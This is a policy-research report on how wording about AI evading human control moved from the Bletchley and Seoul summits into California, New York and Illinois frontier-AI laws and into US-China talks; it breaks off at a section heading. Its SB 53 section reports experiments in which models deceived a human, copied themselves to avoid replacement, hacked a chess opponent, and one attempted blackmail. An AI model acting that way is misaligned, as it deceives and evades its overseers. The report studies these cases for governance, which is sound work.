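Human control of AI returned to high-level diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 through the United States and China, the two countries that had found it hardest to sign the same texts. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said they would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a formal dialogue under that name was to meet by November.

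The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides' accounts of the meeting have little in common. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua reported no reply from Trump and no agreement on the subject.

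The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the American account a day later. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account does not contradict Xi's remark, but he described a rule for major military operations, whereas Xi's remark covered all AI.

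That rule also concerns military uses, which the summits had left out. According to a note on the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris text covered civil uses only, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The rule also addresses a different failure from the one ministers had in mind at Seoul, which was a model evading human oversight. A rule can forbid a general to let a computer choose targets, but a rule addressed to the general does not stop a model from taking control without any decision by the general.

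The evidence of a broader deal is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety limits but gave no details of them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised the disagreement instead, reporting Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Both reports could be accurate if Trump will accept an understanding between two presidents but not international rules for companies.

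### The Manchester Compact

Eleven days after the Shenzhen talks, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, the most direct successor to the summit texts so far. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree the compact. Its central principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

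This is very close to Xi's sentence, but the shared words are "always", "human" and "control", and it would be hard to express the idea without at least two of them. Nothing suggests that Burnham's staff took the phrase from Xinhua.

The first of Burnham's four proposed guardrails is that AI "does what we want" and that people can notice when it fails and intervene. In the terms used at Bletchley and Seoul, the first half is alignment and the second is human oversight. This wording is much better than "issues of control" because a reader can tell what would count as a failure. A trading program that nobody can stop in time would breach the guardrail, and so would a model that hides a failed safety test. But "what we want", like "human intent", doesn't specify whose wishes count, and a government, a company and a customer may want different things.

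The others concern openness about risks, with quick reporting of incidents; independent checks on developers; and keeping AI useful to the public and away from "bad actors". Replication is not mentioned. Burnham emphasised the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human direction. Ministers at Seoul had left this out, although the scientists who met in Beijing two months earlier had included it in their red lines.

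Burnham acted partly on advice from the AI Security Institute, whose four-page letter the government published the same day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

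The compact is still only a proposal with no draft text, and no other government has to accept it. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. These could revive the thresholds from Seoul, but the announcement does not say so. Trump's objections to regulation in Shenzhen are an obvious obstacle, and a compact the United States will sign may resemble the New Delhi text more than the guardrails.

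Delay would matter more this time, because Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces an AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, had asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Britain will have to rely mostly on those commitments if the compact stalls as the Seoul thresholds did.

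## Did California's legislators take their wording from the summits?

California's legislators probably did not take their wording from the summits, at least not directly. State senator Scott Wiener introduced two bills on frontier AI: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This clause shares no two consecutive words with the Seoul ministers' passage on evading human oversight, though it sounds similar. The staff who analysed the bills mostly credited American documents, especially a report that Newsom had commissioned. The summits affected what legislators read, through the International AI Safety Report, but it is much harder to show that they affected the law's wording.

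### The committee analyses

Before a California committee votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis of the bill, its background and the arguments on both sides. These analyses are useful for tracing sources because they often have dozens of footnotes, which bills rarely have. They show what information legislators were given, but not who chose a particular phrase. Outside groups that sponsor a bill often help to draft it, and the sponsors of SB 1047 included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice. People at these groups could have known the summit texts well even if the committees never mentioned those texts.

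SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut their models down, and take precautions against disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Two committee analyses show where the concern about control came from. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote *SB 1047* (2024) for a hearing on 2 April, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote its own *SB 1047* (2024) for a hearing on 18 June.

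### What staff cited for SB 1047

The oldest source on control is the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines that researchers and other experts drew up at a meeting in California in January 2017. According to a summary by Senate staff, one of their aims is to "maintain human control over AI". The California legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, five years before the Bletchley summit.

Staff also quoted two open letters from 2023. In the first, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The second, from the Center for AI Safety, is a single sentence about the risk of extinction and does not mention control.

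In June, Assembly staff added a newer letter at the start of their analysis. In "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Staff repeated those words on the next page to describe the danger that SB 1047 was meant to address. The employees also wrote that "governments across the world" had acknowledged such risks, presumably with Bletchley in mind, among other things. This is the closest that either analysis comes to mentioning the summits.

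SB 1047, the 2024 California bill, used the threshold of 10^26 calculations from President Biden's executive order but had no equivalent of the order's clause on evading "human control or oversight". Senate Judiciary Committee staff noted that the threshold came from the order and compared the bill's duties with the order's reporting rules, but they did not quote the clause. Its absence from the bill is a little surprising, because the order's other two examples of dangerous tasks, which involve weapons and cyberattacks, closely match the first two harms in SB 1047. The bill's third harm was instead a model autonomously doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

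The April analysis includes a letter of support from the Center for AI Safety, which quoted METR, formerly ARC Evals, on the need to check that new models cannot "replicate autonomously". The Center also mentioned that scientists from the United States and China had just called for "red lines", almost certainly referring to the Beijing statement of March 2024. Both probably influenced the Seoul statement, and California legislators had them in their papers seven weeks before ministers adopted it. A later California bill could therefore easily resemble the Seoul text without borrowing from it.

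### Searching for Bletchley and Seoul

The words "Bletchley" and "Seoul" do not appear anywhere in the April or June analysis.

For Seoul, the April result was inevitable because the summit had not happened yet. The June result is only slightly more informative, because Assembly staff copied most of their background section from the Senate's analysis and may never have looked for newer international sources. They wrote that the bill's risk assessments "broadly align with national and international guidelines", but didn't name any. Those guidelines could include the promises that companies had made at Seoul four weeks earlier, but nothing in the analysis confirms it.

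Senate staff's silence about Bletchley is better evidence. By April the Declaration was five months old and well known, and staff were clearly willing to cite international texts. To define artificial intelligence, they set out the definitions used by the OECD, the EU AI Act and several American bodies, and explained that they were combining the international definition with a few words from a US standards agency. Most of the resulting definition survives in SB 53. California therefore did copy non-binding international wording into its law, but that wording came from the OECD, and staff said so.

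One likely reason for ignoring the summits is that both sides were arguing about federal efforts, and the Bletchley Declaration would not have settled that argument. Opponents wanted California to wait for the US AI Safety Institute to finish its work. Supporters replied that leading companies had already made similar promises to the White House.

### How the SB 53 clause took shape

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. It mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, without specifying how safe a model has to be.

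Two versions of the bill show how the clause on control developed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote an analysis of each, both titled *SB 53* (2025). The first, for a hearing on 16 July, covers the version of 8 July. The second, for 11 September, covers the version of 5 September, which has the final definition.

| | 8 July 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause on control | "Evade the control of its large developer or user" | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
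| Where it is | A separate list of "dangerous capabilities" | Inside the definition of "catastrophic risk" |
| What the model must do | Have the "capacity" to evade control | Actually evade control |
| Scale of harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Clause on crimes | "with limited human intervention" | "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |

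The control clause kept almost the same wording but took on a different role. Under the July version of the bill, a model that could copy itself off its developer's servers had a dangerous capability, even if it never did so. Under amendments that Wiener accepted that month, the developer would also have had to tell the state when a model first reached the developer's own threshold for such a capability. By September, the separate list of dangerous capabilities was gone, and catastrophic risk was defined by what a model might do in a single disastrous incident. Capability still matters, because large developers must describe how they assess whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

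Staff listed this merger among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", so industry lobbying shaped the final form of the clause more than any international text did. The edits also made the clause less like the Seoul statement, in which ministers had written of a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. The July draft had at least mentioned capability. The term "dangerous capability" was already common among researchers.

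The legislators also dropped a provision that fitted the Seoul statement fairly well. In July, Wiener agreed that developers should disclose whether they could promptly shut down the model copies they controlled. In September, staff did not list this disclosure among the bill's requirements. Anyone trying to put the ministers' "capacity for meaningful human oversight" into law would have had good reason to keep it.

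Staff gave a reason for including evasion but no source. They wrote that each item on the list had previously required "expert-level knowledge". This makes sense for designing a pathogen or writing a computer virus, but hardly for a model escaping its developer, which no human expert could have done. They also gave a better explanation, that frontier models need so little human prompting that they can "evade control in ways that previous technologies could not".

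### Comparing the clauses word by word

| | SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 | Seoul ministerial statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | "Evading" | "permitting the evasion of" | "evade" |
| What the model evades | "the control of its frontier developer or user" | "human control or oversight" | "human oversight" |
| Means | None listed | "deception or obfuscation" | Safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, autonomous replication and adaptation |
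| Ability or conduct | Conduct in an incident | Ability | "capability or propensity" |
| Who evades | The model | The model, or possibly its user | The model |

SB 53 shares one significant word with the Seoul clause, a form of "evade". It shares two with the executive order, "control" and a form of "evade". Neither overlap is convincing evidence of copying, because these are ordinary words for the idea and SB 53 lacks the older texts' most distinctive phrases, "through means of" and "explicit human approval".

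The sequence of dangers in SB 53 is weak evidence that its drafters drew on the order. The bill lists weapons, cyberattacks, crimes and evading control. Without the crimes, which come from SB 1047, the list matches the order's three examples in the same sequence. California staff had studied the order in 2024, and SB 53 still uses its threshold of 10^26 calculations. Somebody drafting SB 53 could plausibly have gone back to the order for the item on evading control, although President Trump had revoked the order by then. Nobody involved seems to have said so.

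Elsewhere in the definition, one phrase exactly matches the Seoul statement. The clause on crimes contains the words "meaningful human oversight", which also appear in paragraph 1.4 of the statement. The drafters added them between July and September 2025. But the phrase is short and common, and a drafter who wanted something stricter than "limited human intervention" could have arrived at it independently. It also serves a different purpose in each text. The ministers treated meaningful oversight as a safeguard that developers should preserve, while in SB 53 its absence helps determine whether a cyberattack or a theft by an AI model counts towards catastrophic risk.

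The SB 53 clause improves on its predecessors in at least one respect by specifying whose control matters. It appears to cover a stolen model that a thief orders to spread, which the ministers' wording on replication leaves out. Such a model obeys its user but has escaped its developer's control, and the word "or" suggests that escaping either one's control is enough. That word could also cause trouble, because a model that its developer trained to refuse a user's instruction is, in a sense, outside the user's control when it refuses. Such a refusal would rarely cause 50 deaths, however.

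### The International AI Safety Report

The phrase "evade human oversight" appears in the background notes in the papers for SB 53, but not in the bill. In both analyses, staff wrote that some AI systems had "exhibited rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight" and cited eight pages of the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report in a footnote. Governments had backed that report at Bletchley, so there is a documented route from the summits to California's legislators.

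The September analysis does not mention Bletchley or Seoul. It does name the Paris summit in the footnote, which lists "AI Action Summit" as the report's publisher.

It is plausible, but less clear, that the report also influenced the control clause. The clause was in the version of 8 July, before the July hearing for which staff prepared their notes, so it probably did not come from the staff's sentence. But whoever wrote the clause could have read the report, which had been public since January and discusses loss of control at length.

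The bill's introductory findings contain stronger evidence of borrowing. In the July text, legislators warned of "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including loss of control. According to the July analysis, the International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and staff put loss of control under malfunctions. The finding uses the first two of these categories. Legislators may have taken them indirectly, through the report that Newsom had commissioned, since Wiener quoted almost the same list of dangers from it.

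Even where this route is documented, it carried scientists' conclusions rather than diplomats' wording. Bletchley contributed to SB 53 by helping to create a source that staff in Sacramento cited.

The staff's own examples suggest a simpler reason for the interest in evasion:

- In a test, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and claimed to be a human with poor eyesight.
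- A model that researchers had scheduled for replacement copied its code to the computer meant for its successor.
- Models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack their opponent.
- Anthropic's Claude 4, told that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, turned to blackmail.

Three of these four results came out after the Seoul statement, in which ministers had asked for more evidence. A legislator in 2025 could worry about evasion because of these experiments without having heard of the Seoul statement. Staff described the results fairly carefully. In July they wrote that Claude "blackmailed the engineer", but by September they had changed this to "indicated an intent to blackmail". In both versions they noted that all of it had happened in research settings.

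### The EU AI Act

In the September analysis, staff wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". Recital 110 of the Act contains the Bletchley phrase, but the staff's remark could refer to almost anything in the Act, so it doesn't show that the bill's wording came from the recital.

In July, however, the sentence had been longer, continuing "each of which emphasizes flexibility in how policy scope is determined". The inspiration was therefore about which companies the law should cover. When European regulators decide whether a model poses systemic risk, they can consider factors besides computing power, such as its number of business users. California's staff wanted their state to have similar flexibility to update its definitions.

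The EU AI Act's influence on the scope of SB 53 is documented, but there is no evidence that it influenced the bill's clause on control. Staff did not mention Recital 110, and SB 53 has no wording similar to "unintended issues of control".

The passage in the September analysis closest to the Bletchley Declaration is a remark about the challenge of "aligning human intent and the instructions an AI follows". It ends a story about an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and collecting points instead of finishing the race. Staff took the story from Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*, so the remark can be explained without the Declaration.

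### The companies' promises

Wiener's office has said that SB 53 codifies voluntary commitments AI companies had already made. A finding in the July text similarly states that developers "have already voluntarily committed to creating safety and security protocols" and to releasing the results of risk assessments, but it does not identify the commitments.

Three sets of commitments or policies could fit the finding. The first is the White House company commitments of July 2023, which the Senate Judiciary Committee named in 2024. The second is companies' own policies. Anthropic supported SB 53, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many others already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. The third is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, which fit the finding best because the companies' main promise there was to publish a safety framework.

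The Seoul commitments were probably among those Wiener's office had in mind, but this is an inference from their content. Neither Anthropic's letter nor the finding mentions Seoul.

It is also doubtful that SB 53 owes much to the promises companies made at Seoul. SB 1047 already included a mandatory safety protocol by 20 March 2024, two months before those promises, and SB 53 kept the name "safety and security protocol" until legislators changed it to "frontier AI framework" late in the process. The case for influence is stronger on publication. In the spring of 2024, SB 1047 would have required developers to send the protocol only to a state office. The companies then promised at Seoul to publish their frameworks, and later versions of the bill would have made a redacted copy public, as SB 53 does. California did not adopt the firmest promise from Seoul, which was to hold a model back altogether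 in the most extreme case. SB 53 instead requires a developer to explain its approach to such decisions and follow its own framework.

None of this suggests that the wording of California's control clause came through the companies' commitments. The commitments lack the ministers' passage on evading human oversight, so California could have enacted all of them without picking up that wording.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

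The best-documented source for SB 53's language on oversight is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's working group published on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. In a passage that staff quoted in both analyses, the report warned that capable AI systems may become deceptive, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms designed to ensure their safety". It used this warning to argue for attention to the models that companies run internally before release.

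Three weeks later, SB 53 required developers to manage the risks of internal use, "including risks resulting from a foundation model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The final version has the same clause, with "frontier" in place of "foundation".

Three identical words would prove little by themselves, but these concern the same narrow subject, the dates fit, and the people behind the bill acknowledged the report's influence. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, wrote in a letter with other groups that some required parts of the safety protocols, including the one on internal use, "directly mirror recommendations in the Report". Wiener also presented the whole bill as drawing on the report. No other wording about oversight or control in SB 53 has such a clear origin.

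The passages that staff quoted do not suggest that the experts took the idea from the summits, which would have been an indirect link. In them, the experts cite the EU AI Act and work by Nelson and colleagues on how to set thresholds, along with warnings that Google and OpenAI published about their own models. They also draw lessons from the tobacco and energy industries, which knew about the harm they were doing long before the public did. The Secure AI Project adds that the report prominently cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on their openness. None of these passages mentions Bletchley or Seoul.

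At least one of the group's leaders, Cuéllar, must have known about the summits, since his institution had published an assessment of them. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the summits influenced the group without being acknowledged.

In the debate over SB 53, both sides treated the California report as the authority. Supporters used it to justify nearly every part of the bill. On the other side, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted its experts, who had cautioned against rules based on a company's size because small developers such as DeepSeek can build powerful models too.

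## How did the wording spread to New York, Illinois and other states?

The wording spread mostly by copying from one state to another. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 3261, both repeat word for word California's clause about a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Illinois then enacted a different bill, SB 315, which lawyers describe as modelled on the California and New York laws. The copying may not have started in California, though, because New York legislators had nearly the same clause by early June 2025, a month before the California draft of 8 July. Nobody drafting these texts needed to work from a summit statement, so Bletchley and Seoul probably influenced them only indirectly, if at all.

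### New York had the phrase by June 2025

State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act on 27 March 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*, it drew on lessons from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed. Like SB 1047, it was meant to make developers guard against "critical harm", which included a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

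The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) has no clause on evading control. Its closest wording is "escape of the model weights", in a list of incidents that developers would have to report. Theft and accidental release are separate items, so "escape" presumably covers a model that copies itself out.

The evasion clause first appears in a revised version of the New York State Senate's bill, numbered 6953-A, which would have required developers to describe how they test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user". The Senate printed the next version on 9 June, and both chambers passed it three days later, according to Plural's record of the bill's progress, *S 6953* (2025).

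California's draft of 8 July contains the same nine words in the same order. Two drafters could independently write about evading control, but they would be unlikely to both add "of its large developer or user". New York's wording predates the 8 July draft, so California may have copied it, or both states may have used something older, such as a previous draft of SB 53 or a proposal from advocates active in both capitals.

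New York also adopted similar wording before California for a second phrase, which matters more for judging the summits' influence. SB 53's only exact match with the ministers' passage on evasion is "meaningful human oversight", which entered its clause on crimes between July and September 2025. By June, the New York State Senate had already changed "limited human intervention" in its own bill to "no meaningful human intervention". A drafter in Sacramento who had read that needed to add only "oversight" and "supervision" to produce California's final clause. The New York bill is therefore a simpler explanation for the wording than the Seoul statement, but it is still a guess, since no one involved seems to have explained the edit.

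| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause on control | None | "evade the control of its large developer or user" | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Where it is | | A list of things to test for | The definition of "catastrophic risk" |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
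| Clause on crimes | "limited human intervention" | "no meaningful human intervention" | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Incident closest to an escape | "escape of the model weights" | The same | "loss of control" that causes death or bodily injury |

### New York adopts California's text

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, when California's SB 53 was already law. She had negotiated changes with the sponsors, which the legislature would pass the following year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes her statement that the act "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and would create "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states.

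Amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with language from California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. "Critical harm" became "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two states' definitions of that term as "Identical".

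The copying is evident from the New York text even without the governor's statement. In their findings, as printed by the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits AI could bring to New Yorkers, though this is a more obvious priority for California. The definition of catastrophic risk also mentions "theft by false pretense", although New York's penal law usually calls this kind of crime larceny. These details are better evidence of copying than the control clause, because a New York drafter starting from scratch would have had little reason to write them.

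New York also copied most of California's text on oversight. Large developers must explain how they manage the risk of a model they use internally "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The phrase in SB 53 almost certainly comes from the report Newsom commissioned. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. New York took this clause from California, although the Seoul ministers had already named deception as a way of evading oversight.

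New York gave up some protections when it amended its act. Under the June text, a developer would have had to report escaped model weights if the escape was evidence of increased risk, even if nobody was hurt. Under the amended act, loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators also dropped a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But they lowered the number of casualties that makes a risk catastrophic, and kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* dates the start of enforcement to January 2027.

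### What the New York sponsors cited

Gounardes and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, relied on much the same sources as California's legislators. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI". An earlier Senate press release links to both that report and the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Governments had backed the international report at Bletchley, so New York's connection to the summits, like California's, is documented but indirect.

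The signing announcement gives two examples of severe risk, bioweapons and automated crime. It does not mention Bletchley, Seoul, self-replication or models that deceive their developers. In another release from the New York State Senate, Gounardes raised a concern about misuse, saying companies should have a safety plan "so their products aren't used to hurt people".

A release on the New York State Senate site contains one possible trace of a summit, a link whose address ends in "ahead-ai-safety-summit". The sponsors had apparently read something published in the run-up to a summit and so knew the summits existed. This is not evidence that they took a phrase from a summit text, especially since their first draft had no clause on evasion.

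### Illinois copies the definition

SB 3261, which Illinois legislators considered in 2026, combines California's rules for frontier models with new rules on chatbots and children. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* defines catastrophic risk as California and New York do. The Illinois and New York definitions begin with 31 identical words, and the first difference is that New York spells out "fifty". The items that follow are also the same:

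- *Weapons.* The model provides "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- *Crimes.* The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- *Control.* The model is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

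In New York the risk must come from a model "doing any of the following", which the Illinois drafters shortened to "doing the following". On its own, the shorter phrase might suggest that a model has to do all three things listed, but the list ends with "or", so the cut probably changes nothing.

Illinois adapted California's findings more carefully than New York did. SB 3261 lists agriculture instead of wildfires among the areas where AI can bring benefits. It also keeps California's warning about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including "loss of control", whereas New York's version stops at "catastrophic risks". The words New York dropped probably go back to the International AI Safety Report, perhaps by way of Newsom's experts. They may therefore be the clearest connection between the Bletchley summit and any Illinois text, although they reached Illinois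 through a scientific report and a California bill.

Illinois legislators also added to the wording they copied. Under SB 3261, loss of control would count as an incident if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk, even if it caused no injury. Developers would also have to consider the danger of using their own models for AI research in ways that increase such risk. The scientists' red lines from Beijing had covered something similar, but by 2026 the idea was familiar enough that legislators didn't need to take it from any particular source.

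### The law Illinois enacted

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, into law on 6 July 2026. According to the summary in *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the act's catastrophic risks include a model causing mass casualties or property damage by "escaping its developer’s control".

Illinois legislators largely modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says they did so "in significant part". Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that the bill builds on both laws to create a national standard driven by the states.

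The main new requirement in SB 315 is that large developers pay for independent audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Gounardes's earlier bill in New York would originally have required annual audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have it audited start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

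Shared wording helps companies that release a model nationally, because they have to follow every state's rules at once and one definition of catastrophic risk is much easier to apply than three. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard. Copying also weakens the complaint that states are creating a patchwork of conflicting rules, which was useful when President Trump was trying to limit state regulation of AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the three laws as evidence of "a meaningful consensus" that Congress should build on.

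The identical wording is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because the three legislatures did not independently decide to regulate models that evade control. California settled on a definition, the second state adopted it to match, and the third drew on both. All three laws have wording similar to the Seoul statement, but the second and third add almost no evidence of its influence, since the ministers could have influenced the copied wording only indirectly, through California's clause.

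New York also copied a drafting mistake from California. The words "or user" could make a model's refusal of a dangerous request count as evading control.

### The Illinois bill that pointed to Brussels

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a very different bill, SB 3444, on 4 February 2026. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol.

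SB 3444 has no clause on evading control. Its definition of critical harm resembles the one in New York's text of June 2025, and both use the figure of 100 casualties and the phrase "no meaningful human intervention". The bill also uses the term "critical risk" without defining it, as the first version of the RAISE Act did. Undefined terms are often left over from earlier documents, so the two bills may share a source, although drafters could easily have made the same mistake independently.

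SB 3444, which does not mention control, arguably has a stronger link to Bletchley than any of the bills that do. A developer could satisfy it by agreeing to the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. Article 56 is the basis for the EU's Code of Practice, whose loss-of-control category rests partly on the recital containing the Bletchley phrase. An Illinois developer could therefore have taken on a duty that the Bletchley wording had helped to justify. A search for matching text would miss this link because the bill contains none of that wording.

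The route was optional, however. A developer could instead have signed a testing agreement with a federal agency or complied with a similar law in another state.

| Text | Control wording | Scale of harm | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Law, with enforcement from January 2027 |
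| Illinois SB 3261 | The same | The same | Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |
| Illinois SB 3444 | None | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |
| Illinois SB 315 | "escaping its developer’s control", as summarised by NYU Stern | Mass casualties or property damage | Law, taking effect in 2027 and 2028 |

### Measuring copied language

The best study of copying in American AI bills is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University. It covers 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress.

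The researchers split each bill into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. A program compared the remaining sentences with those in a model bill, a template that an outside group writes for legislators to adapt. It scored each pair by how many insertions and deletions it would take to turn one sentence into the other. They called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80% or more.

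The 80% threshold allows small edits. On a basic version of this measure, California's control clauses of July and September 2025 are about 87% alike, even though "large developer" had changed to "frontier developer" by September.

Pham and colleagues tested three templates and found 12 bills highly similar to one on online civil rights from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, nine similar to one reportedly promoted by the human resources company Workday, and four similar to one from the American Legislative Exchange Council. Together these make up at most 25 bills, or about 1.4% of the total.

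Pham and colleagues looked for copies of three particular documents, not for bills that copied each other, so their result does not show that copying is rare. The result also depends on the similarity threshold they chose. Journalists at The Record had previously identified six state bills that resembled the Workday template. Pham and colleagues largely confirmed this, but Connecticut's SB 2 fell below their threshold, and an Oklahoma bill that the journalists had not listed was above it.

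The study barely covers frontier AI. None of its templates is about models escaping control, and none of the seven themes the researchers used to sort the bills is about catastrophic risk. The sample also ends before New York passed the RAISE Act or California enacted SB 53. The same method would probably flag SB 3261 if someone compared it with SB 53, because the findings and definitions match sentence after sentence. But it would miss a bill that took only the control clause, which is nine words long and, even if detected, would be one match rather than ten. Reading the bills is still the best way to find short phrases like those in the summit texts.

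### A model bill on liability

Advocacy groups have begun to write templates for frontier AI too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, published one called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, with a blank for the state's name. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. It covers harm on the scale of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or $1 billion in property damage within a year, as well as serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

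The template has no category for evading control because a developer's liability would not depend on it. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model "acted autonomously" or contrary to its design, and victims would not have to prove an "absence of human control". If a model shut down a power grid, the developer would owe the same compensation whether the model had evaded its operators' control or followed their instructions. The template therefore avoids having to define control, which neither the summits nor the states have done very well. Its drawback is that victims can sue only after a disaster, whereas California and New York require large developers to plan for evasion beforehand.

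If legislators adopt the template, the copies should be easy to recognise, because a state that copied the text in a hurry would probably copy its errors too. The definitions skip from number 3 to number 5, and several clauses use the undefined term "high-capability AI model".

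## Did Congress and other national legislatures reuse the summit wording?

Congress and other national legislatures have mostly not reused the summit wording. Since 2025, members of the US Congress have proposed several bills about AI systems that people cannot control, but none is known to repeat a distinctive phrase from Bletchley or Seoul. The main Senate bill borrows from President Biden's executive order and probably from a research paper on deceptive models, and a House bill borrows from the Senate one. South Korea and Japan have passed AI laws that don't mention models escaping control. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, has no statute on frontier AI.

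### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

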